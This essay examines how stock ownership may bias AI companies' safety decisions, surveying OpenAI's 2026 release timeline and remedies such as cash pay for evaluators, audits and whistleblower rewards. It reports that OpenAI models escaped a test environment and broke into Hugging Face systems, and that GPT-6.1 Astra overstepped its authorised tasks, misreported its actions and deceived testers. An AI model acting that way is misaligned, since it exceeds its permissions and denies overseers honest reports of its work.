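| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June | OpenAI files preliminary paperwork for an IPO |
| July | OpenAI discloses that its models escaped a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models |
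| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it is slowing work on a new model, Astra, which may have "critical" hacking ability |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it has paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra |
| 13–14 September | Altman rules out an IPO in 2026 |
| 28 September | OpenAI confirms that it will not launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October |

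The August pause was costly. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that tighter security had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. It estimated that monitoring models for dangerous behaviour took about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. The pause also came only two months after OpenAI had filed for an IPO (AP, 2026), when signs of slower progress could have worried investors.

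Here too, the company had its own reasons to be careful. It had just suffered an embarrassing break-in by its own models, and a second one could have hurt its reputation much more. Several senior safety staff, including Heidecke, had recently left. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, argued that even more researchers would have left if the company had not paused. He still considered the effort legitimate, as did Toner, who had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023 and had no obvious reason to flatter him.

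Anthropic made the opposite decision in the same week. It said on 14 August that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Both companies were preparing for IPOs and had leaders or founders with enormous stakes, so the size of those stakes can't explain why only OpenAI paused. The break-ins differed, since OpenAI's models had escaped their test environment while Anthropic had accidentally given its models internet access. The companies may also have sincerely disagreed about how well their safeguards worked.

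OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after it first announced the slowdown. By then the company had concluded that the model did reach its "Critical" level for hacking, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the release as the company's first at that level and reports significantly stronger protections. The short delay was enough if those protections work, but otherwise it only made a risky launch look cautious. Outsiders have little basis for judging which is true, particularly because OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework at the time.

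By contrast, OpenAI cancelled the planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised tasks and telling users what it had done. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was also more deceptive than its predecessor in tests.

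These faults would have mattered to customers as well as the public. A business that lets an AI agent edit its files or spend its money needs to know that the agent will stop where it should and report honestly. A company could lose customers by selling an agent that does neither, so even one that cared only about revenue might have sent the model back for more work. The decision is better evidence that OpenAI will hold back an unreliable product than that it will hold back a reliable one that endangers other people.

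The delay may also have cost OpenAI less than it appears. Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra and two other models, Sol and Luna, earlier that month, so it still had new products to sell. It was also short of computing power. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that heavy use of Astra had led the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company that is turning away customers loses fewer sales by postponing another model. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by mid-November, so the delay lasted only weeks.

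OpenAI also had no imminent IPO when it shelved the model. Two weeks earlier, Altman had told Fortune that safety work made this an "ill-advised moment" to go public (Stan, 2026, *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*). Delaying the IPO could be a stronger sign of caution than shelving the model, because it kept staff from selling their shares on a public market. But OpenAI had bought shares from staff only the month before, which made the wait easier. Private companies also face less scrutiny of their finances, so Altman may have had business reasons to wait as well as safety ones.

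The role of private wealth is especially hard to judge when a company has no public share price. If a listed company shelves its next flagship model, its employees see the effect on their wealth the same day. At OpenAI, nobody would know the effect until the next share sale or funding round, and a better model might have arrived by then. Anthropic is now a listed company, so its decisions may be more revealing.

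Public examples are also unrepresentative. Companies like to announce that they have been careful, while a hurried test usually becomes known only if someone leaks it or testifies about it. Counting the cases on each side therefore doesn't show how often leaders put safety first.

### Sam Altman as a comparison

Altman could be a useful comparison because he runs OpenAI but says he owns no equity in it. If stock were the main cause of haste, we would expect him to be more careful than leaders with billions of dollars at stake. Yet the most specific allegation that someone at OpenAI tried to avoid a safety review is against him. If Murati's account is correct, a leader can want to hurry for reasons other than stock in his company.

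In October 2026 Altman said that OpenAI would put its mission ahead of its share price, and that if the price drops, "then it falls" (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*). This promise is easier for him to make than for Brockman, who would lose about $300 million if the company's value fell by 1%.

But Altman has financial interests in OpenAI's success. The Star's *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026), a Reuters report on a court filing, describes his holdings in nine companies that had done business with OpenAI. The largest was a $1.7 billion stake in Helion Energy, which is trying to generate electricity from nuclear fusion. That equals more than 40% of his fortune, which Forbes estimates at $4 billion. He also has a stake in a fund that has invested in OpenAI, according to World Auto Forum's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman denies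 betraying Elon Musk*, so he could profit indirectly if OpenAI's value rises.

These interests vary greatly in size. OpenAI agreed to a $10 billion computing deal with the chip company Cerebras, but Altman's stake in the company was worth only $3.2 million. If that stake doubled in value, his fortune would grow by less than 0.1%. His stake in Helion matters far more. AI data centres use huge amounts of electricity, so faster growth in AI makes a new source of power more valuable, and OpenAI has signed an agreement to buy energy from Helion.

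Altman told the court that he had recused himself "on both sides" of that agreement, taking no part in either company's decision. The Law Reporters' *Altman Holds Stakes Worth Over $2B in Companies Linked to OpenAI* adds that he had earlier asked OpenAI's board to explore working with Helion and had supported the idea. He did help negotiate a $200 million data deal with Reddit, in which he also held a large stake. According to GeekWire, he said that the board had asked him to because he knew the most about it, and that the board would approve the final terms.

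A chief executive can recuse himself from a contract in which he has a personal stake, but not from decisions about how fast the company should grow. If Altman approves a model that brings in millions of users, OpenAI will need more electricity, and his stake in the fusion company Helion may become more valuable even if he never discusses it with anyone.

Still, Altman's financial interest is much weaker than Brockman's. He would lose $300 million only if the combined value of his investments in OpenAI's business partners fell by roughly 13%, and one delayed model is unlikely to cause that. Helion's value probably depends far more on whether its fusion technology works than on when OpenAI releases a model. His case is therefore still some evidence that a leader may rush a release without a large direct stake, though it can't show how he would behave with no financial interest at all.

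Altman may also have hoped to receive equity later. In 2024 Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, confirmed that the directors had discussed giving Altman some, but said they had not decided anything. Running the company that builds the most powerful AI would also bring Altman fame and influence, whether or not it made him richer.

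## Ways to separate safety judgements from personal gain

No change in pay is likely to make a company's safety judgements fully impartial, because Altman's case suggests that a leader without direct equity may still want to hurry. But a company can change what its testers own much more easily than it can remove competition or ambition.

### Paying risk evaluators in cash

The simplest proposal is to give the people who judge risk cash instead of stock. Scholl (2024) argued in *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that nearly everyone whose job is to warn of danger at an AI company could lose a huge amount of money by doing so. An evaluator with no stock would lose nothing directly if a failed test delayed a release, and she would gain less from a hasty launch. She would therefore have less reason to misread a result or avoid objecting, though she would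 still depend on the company for her salary.

Nobody has published a comparison of AI evaluators with and without stock, but an experiment with bank staff shows that pay can change how professionals rate risk. In *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2015) asked experienced loan officers in India to assess real applications for loans whose outcomes the researchers already knew. Some schemes rewarded officers just for approving loans, while others paid them for loans that borrowers had repaid and penalised them for defaults. Officers checked applications more carefully and made more profitable decisions when their pay depended on repayment. They also rated the same loans as significantly less risky when they were rewarded just for approving them.

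The loan study resembles a decision to release a model more closely than the experiment with buyers' and sellers' agents does, in which the form of pay made no significant difference. It suggests that owning stock could change how dangerous a model looks to a tester, although loans are a much more familiar risk than AI models.

Paying evaluators in cash instead of equity would not cost a large AI company very much. A commenter on Scholl's post estimated that mid-level engineers and researchers at these companies earned $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity. At that rate, replacing the equity with cash for 100 evaluators would cost nearly $60 million a year. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) gives Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 as $16.3 billion, or about $90 million a day.

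Paying evaluators in cash would make it harder to keep good ones when the stock is rising fast. Anthropic stock worth $600,000 at the $58 billion valuation was worth about $16 million at the IPO, so an evaluator who had chosen cash would have seen a colleague become far richer for similar work. Evaluators would also keep the stock they already own unless the company bought it back. Scholl's argument applies to the people who approve releases too, but many of them founded the company and are unlikely to give up their shares.

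### Whether a costly warning is more believable

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, favoured cash pay on balance, but he objected in a reply to Scholl that a warning from an evaluator who owns stock is a costly signal, believable because she loses money by giving it. Colleagues who own the same stock may also be readier to accept a painful decision from someone who loses money alongside them.

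This is a good point about the warnings evaluators give, but the same cost will discourage them from giving others. Suppose that 20 out of 100 models are dangerous and evaluators with stock speak up only when they are very sure. The numbers below are invented to show the trade-off.

| | Evaluators with cash pay | Evaluators with stock |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about the 20 dangerous models | 18 | 10 |
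| Warnings about the 80 safe models | 16 | 2 |
| Chance that a model is dangerous after a warning | 53% | 83% |
| Chance that a model is dangerous after no warning | 3% | 11% |

When safety evaluators own company stock, their warnings are more believable, but a lack of warnings is weaker evidence that a model is safe. This is a bad tradeoff for a company that releases models because its evaluators have found nothing alarming. If managers act on every warning, they stop 18 dangerous releases when evaluators are paid in cash and only ten when evaluators own stock.

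The objection holds if managers ignore any warning that is only about 50% likely to be right. They would then stop ten dangerous releases if the evaluators held stock and none if the evaluators were paid in cash. Greenblatt was partly worried about companies like this, since he did not expect real companies to have ideal procedures for managing risk.

A company can make warnings believable without employees giving up money. A tester who reports that a model broke into a network can show the transcript, and a second team can repeat the test. Managers can also decide in advance which result will stop a release, so that nobody has to judge the tester's sincerity. People learn more from a personal sacrifice when they can't see the evidence, as when Kokotajlo risked his OpenAI equity and Coxon left before his Anthropic stock vested.

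### Joe Carlsmith's decision to accept stock

An employee can also refuse stock without a company rule. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written at length about the risk of an AI takeover, had to decide whether to refuse it when he joined Anthropic to help design Claude's character. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) wrote that AI had at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future. He also acknowledged that equity might distort his judgement, and said he would try to arrange his lifestyle and commitments so that he could comfortably leave the company or see its stock lose value.

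Scholl asked why he felt comfortable accepting equity. Carlsmith replied that the conflict was real, both because equity could bias him and because his interests would differ from the world's, but that the sum was too large to turn down casually. He wanted to be able to give money away, fund his own projects and help his family, and he valued security. He planned to accept the stock for now and reconsider if his role or the situation changed.

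This account is unusually candid. Living modestly should protect him from financial strain and make it easier to resign, but it does less to reduce bias, because a person who can afford to lose $5 million would still rather keep it. If he waits to reconsider and the share price rises, giving up the stock becomes more expensive. He is also the one who has to decide whether his own conflict of interest has become serious.

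Carlsmith also worried about other people following his example. If only safety researchers refused equity and nobody replaced it with cash, they would take a very large pay cut, and some able people would choose other work. A company-wide rule with equal pay would avoid this.

Another Anthropic employee, who had made a legally binding pledge to give half of their equity to charity, replied that the stock hardly affected their decisions. The employee could not recall ever thinking about it when arguing for something that would cost Anthropic money. They thought friends, colleagues and a secure, high-status job distorted their views far more.

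The first of these arguments is weak, because the agents in the company sale experiment noticed only a small part of their own bias. The same experiment gives some support to the second argument, since being on a side was enough to bias them. But a larger bias is not a reason to keep a smaller one that would be easier to remove.

The employee also argued that because many colleagues plan to donate to similar causes, the employee would have about 99% as much charitable reason to want Anthropic to succeed even without any stock. If so, one person refusing stock achieves very little, and the stock that everyone else has promised to charity may matter more.

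### What the founders' 80% pledge leaves

If each of Anthropic's founders gave away 80% of the $19.9 billion stake that Fore reports, each would keep just under $4 billion. A 1% fall in the share price would then cost a founder about $40 million instead of $199 million.

That is a large reduction, but the remaining stake is still enormous. In the worked example of an early release, with a 5% fall in the share price after an accident, concern for the public outweighed the money only for people with less than $16 million in stock. A founder would have to give away more than 99.9% to get below $16 million.

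*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic's IPO filing describes the founders' pledge as a statement of intent without legal force, and that the founders have not yet settled when they will give or to whom. Their shares are also subject to a lock-up of up to a year. The pledge would not reduce the founders' power. Sataua notes that a founder could give away 98% of their stock and still help control the special share that carries 50.1% of general shareholder votes.

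Even a binding pledge to donate might leave a strong bias, because people care about the causes they support. A 1% fall in the share price would cut the value of one founder's promised gift by $159 million. If a good health charity can save a life for $5,000, that money could save about 32,000 lives. A generous founder could feel that loss more strongly than a personal financial loss.

The founder might have a good reason to count these donations, since they would help people. In the worked example, the public should accept at most a 0.2% chance of a $100 billion harm in exchange for a $200 million benefit. But the early release would also add 0.1%, or $112 million, to the value of the seven founders' promised gifts. A founder who counts that as an extra benefit would accept a risk of up to 0.31%, about one and a half times the public's limit.

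The greater danger is that people find it hard to suspect a charitable motive of biasing them. Someone who notices that they want a bigger house may correct for it, but a wish to save thousands of lives feels like a reason to be trusted. Moore and colleagues suggest that loyalty changes people's beliefs more than money does, and that would apply here too.

Anthropic's donation scheme for employees may increase this kind of stake. According to comments on Carlsmith's post, the company gives three shares for every one that relatively early employees donate, on up to half of their equity. An early employee with $10 million in stock could pledge half of it, and the company would add $15 million. A 1% fall in the share price would then cost her $50,000 instead of $100,000, but it would cost her chosen charities $200,000. About half the staff take part, according to Canelakes.

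A founder's financial link to the share price ends only when someone sells the stock. A founder could therefore do much more to reduce the conflict of interest by giving shares irrevocably, as soon as the lock-up allows, to charities that sell them straight away. The charities would miss out on any later rise in the price, a real cost if the company does well.

### Disclosing what evaluators own

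AI developers could state in each safety report how much company stock its authors own, much as medical journals ask authors to declare their financial ties. Disclosure doesn't remove the conflict of interest, but it is meant to help readers allow for any bias.

Disclosing an adviser's financial interest can make the advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to guess the value of coins in jars that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jars closely sent each guesser a suggestion. Advisers who earned more for accurate guesses suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more for high guesses suggested about $20 when the guessers were not told about this incentive and about $24 when they were.

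The guessers discounted the advice when they knew about the conflict, but not enough to offset the advisers' extra exaggeration. With disclosure, the guessers earned less than without it, and the advisers earned more. Some advisers may have exaggerated because they expected the guessers to discount their advice. Others may have felt it was fair to push their own interests once the guessers had been warned.

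These advisers had no professional reputation to protect, and nobody checked their work. A tester who publishes her transcripts along with her conclusions has less room to exaggerate, so developers should disclose evidence as well as stock holdings. If a report said only that its authors may own shares, readers would not know how far to discount the result.

Disclosure may work better by changing what people choose to own. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) found that advisers who would have to disclose a conflict were more likely to avoid it when they could. An evaluator who had to print the value of her stock on every report might sell it or ask to be paid in cash instead. But this would not help an evaluator who cannot yet sell her stock.

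### Recusal and independent decision-makers

Recusal, or stepping aside from a decision, goes further than disclosure, but it is much less practical for a model release than for a single contract such as OpenAI's with Helion. If everyone at Anthropic with more than $1 million in stock stepped aside, only about 200 employees would remain, and most of the people who know the model best would probably be excluded from the decision.

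Some conflicts of interest would remain even if the stock were sold. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, Karnofsky (2024) explained that he could not claim to be impartial about Anthropic whether or not his wife owned equity. His new job at Carnegie gave him no authority over grants, which had a similar effect to recusal. That protection ended when he left the job, and he later went to work for Anthropic.

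A more modest rule would keep the experts but add people who have nothing to gain. William Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years, proposes in *Principles for the AGI Race* that a decision with a risk of disaster should always involve someone who doesn't have vast amounts of money or power at stake. He was uncomfortable with OpenAI's rules for releasing dangerous models because a safety group could advise the chief executive, who could overrule it. Independent members therefore need a vote or a veto.

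Studies of the committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on new drugs suggest that removing members with financial conflicts of interest might change fewer decisions than one would hope. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at Food and Drug Administration Drug Advisory Committee Meetings* (Lurie et al., 2006) found that members rarely recused themselves. Excluding the votes of members with conflicts would have made the margins less favourable to the drugs but would not have changed the outcome of any vote studied.

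The type of financial conflict seems to matter, though. In *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, Pham-Kanter (2014) found that committee members with financial ties only to the drug's maker voted for it about 63% of the time, compared with an average of about 52%. Members who also had ties to its competitors showed no such bias. An AI company might therefore reduce this bias by swapping evaluators' stock for shares in a broad fund. The evaluators would then gain little if their employer beat a rival, although they might still gain if the whole industry moved faster.

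Anthropic intends its Long-Term Benefit Trust to be independent. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the Trust's members as "financially disinterested trustees" with the power to elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. The trustees can therefore replace directors who take too many risks, which matters more than the ability to give non-binding advice.

Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. If he is right, the people with the most money at stake can override trustees who have none at stake. They might hesitate to do so in public, but the safeguard would still depend on stockholders accepting it, so it would be weakest when a safety decision would cost them the most money.

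### Pay that a company can take back

Cash pay makes evaluators indifferent to the share price. Leaders, though, will probably always own a lot of stock, so it may be better to make them lose more after a disaster. A company could hold back part of their pay for several years and cancel it if a model caused serious harm, or reclaim money it had already paid.

The case for waiting comes partly from banking. Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, calculated that the top executives of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers took out about $2.4 billion in cash bonuses and share sales between 2000 and 2008, the year both banks collapsed. The executives kept that money when the shares they still owned lost nearly all their value.

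Making people keep their shares for longer may not be enough, however. In *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2011) found no evidence that banks did better in the crisis when their chief executives' interests were more closely aligned with shareholders'. The executives generally did not sell their shares before the crash, and they lost heavily. They may not have seen the danger, in which case the prospect of even larger losses would not have helped.

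An older and more encouraging example comes from New England banks between 1867 and 1880, when bankers could lose personal property if their bank failed. New laws protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but only for couples who married after the laws passed. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) found that banks run by men with this protection, who had less to lose, borrowed more heavily, broke lending rules more often and lost more in the depression of the 1870s.

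Shares can rise in value if a risk pays off, whereas family property could only be lost. An AI company could create an incentive like that of family property by holding back a fixed sum in cash. In the worked example, an employee with $10 million in stock gains $5,000 on average from an early release. If the company also held back $500,000 of her pay and would cancel it after an accident, the 1% risk of an accident would cost her $5,000 on average, so she would no longer gain by hurrying. For the same effect, a founder with $20 billion in stock would need $1 billion at risk.

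The sum at risk would have to be much larger to deter a founder from risking a rare disaster. If the disaster had a 0.1% chance and would halve the share price, the founder would need to have $10 billion at risk, which is half the stake. A penalty would make no difference to someone who expects the disaster to kill everyone.

A company would also have to prove which decision caused the harm, perhaps years later. Wells Fargo's board took back about $69 million from its former chief executive, John Stumpf, after staff opened huge numbers of accounts without customers' permission. But the board acted only after the scandal became public, and fake accounts are easier to trace than an attack by someone who may have used several AI models.

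Delaying pay can weaken useful incentives as well. When Cole and colleagues told loan officers that their bonuses would be paid three months later, the bonuses did less to improve the officers' decisions. Holding back pay could also make employees keep quiet if the company can cancel it when they resign. Employees should therefore keep the right to the money after leaving, and someone other than their manager should make any decision to cancel it.

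### Regular share sales and longer grants

An employee who can sell some stock every few months is less likely to run short of cash for a tax bill, and has less reason to care whether a launch comes before or after a particular sale. But regular sales do not necessarily reduce her financial stake in the company. If she owns $10 million in stock, and each year sells $2 million and receives $2 million in new grants, she still has $10 million at stake.

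A tester at a listed company who discovers a danger serious enough to move the share price has inside information, so she usually can't legally sell her shares until the company makes it public. Until then, her savings may depend on her own unpublished report. US rules let employees avoid this by setting the dates and amounts of their sales before they know of any bad news. Such a plan would reduce worry and remove the temptation to time a report around a sale, but a delayed release could still cost the tester money on any shares she had not yet sold.

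Three-year grants would ease financial strain for independent researchers. A funder could also pay a few months in advance, and hold the whole amount in cash so that a fall in one company's share price could not end the grant. However, a long grant would make it harder for a funder to stop paying for a project that turned out to be poor. A grant with a review after 18 months and a guaranteed six months' notice might be a reasonable compromise.

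### Independent audits and who pays for them

Outside auditors can check a company even if its own staff keep their stock. SB 315, signed in July 2026, makes Illinois the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

An auditor who owns no stock in the developer may still want to be hired again the following year. The auditors who were asked to imagine working for different clients leaned towards their imagined client, even though no real fee was at stake. If developers choose and pay their own auditors, as companies usually do for financial audits, a law could replace one conflict of interest with another.

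An experiment in Gujarat, India, tested a way to make auditors more independent of the firms they audit. Factories there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and each factory chose and paid its own. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that auditors reported only 7% of these factories as breaking the limit for particles in smoke, when 59% did. For another group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. The auditors became 80% less likely to pass a reading that was over the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

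The researchers made all these changes together, so the improvement may not have come from the central fund alone. Rechecking may have been just as important, and it is easier to measure a chimney's emissions again than to settle a disagreement about an AI model. Still, this is unusually good evidence that inspectors can become much more honest when the companies they inspect no longer choose and pay them.

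Anthropic's current arrangement is closer to the old system in Gujarat. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that staff from the consulting company Accenture would work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's, and that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) points out that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and that Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic says that money from a shared pool or a government would be better, but that neither source exists yet.

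Anthropic has also given access to METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) includes a rule that evaluators "shouldn't hold equity in the company they're evaluating". This standard is sensible, and evidently stricter than the one Anthropic applies to its own testers.

An evaluator can own no stock in an AI company and still not be independent. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, partly because METR shares a research centre with some AI company staff and acknowledges strong social ties between its people and those at AI companies. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for financial auditors. Those rules may be too strict for a field with so few experts, but the concern about social ties is consistent with the evidence that loyalty can bias people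 who have no money at stake. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes.

Control over publication is another weakness. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said, plausibly, that this information could help other developers advance faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say that evidence was missing, but readers have to take those conclusions largely on trust. A government auditor with access to the full version could check them without giving secrets to rivals.

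In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes laws requiring testing, auditing and embedded evaluators throughout the industry. A law could stop developers from ending an evaluation because they disliked the findings. It could also require every large developer to pay a fee and let a public body choose the auditors, which would make the arrangement more like the one that worked in Gujarat.

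### Protecting people who report problems

Auditors rely on visits and on what a company shows them, so they may miss a danger that an employee knows about. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the authorities or to a manager who can investigate. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report problems internally and keep them informed of the company's response.

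The law directly reduces what employees risk by dissenting, but it protects a fairly narrow group. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so it may leave out contractors and product engineers who happen to notice a problem. It also doesn't specifically protect someone who goes to a newspaper. This limits leaks of dangerous or secret information, but it leaves employees with few options if the authorities do nothing.

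A reward for whistleblowing could make up for any fall in the value of an employee's stock. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) found that employees exposed 41% of fraud cases in health care, where people who report fraud against the government can receive a share of the money it recovers. Employees exposed 14% in other industries, where such rewards are less often available. Health care differs in other ways too, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

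A whistleblower's share of the fines would be small under SB 53, which caps them at $1 million per violation. Thirty percent of the maximum would be $300,000, and an employee with $10 million in stock would lose that much if her report lowered the share price by 3%. A reward large enough to matter would need another source of money, such as a fund financed by a fee on developers. It would also give employees a financial reason to exaggerate, so the fund should pay only after investigators confirm the danger.
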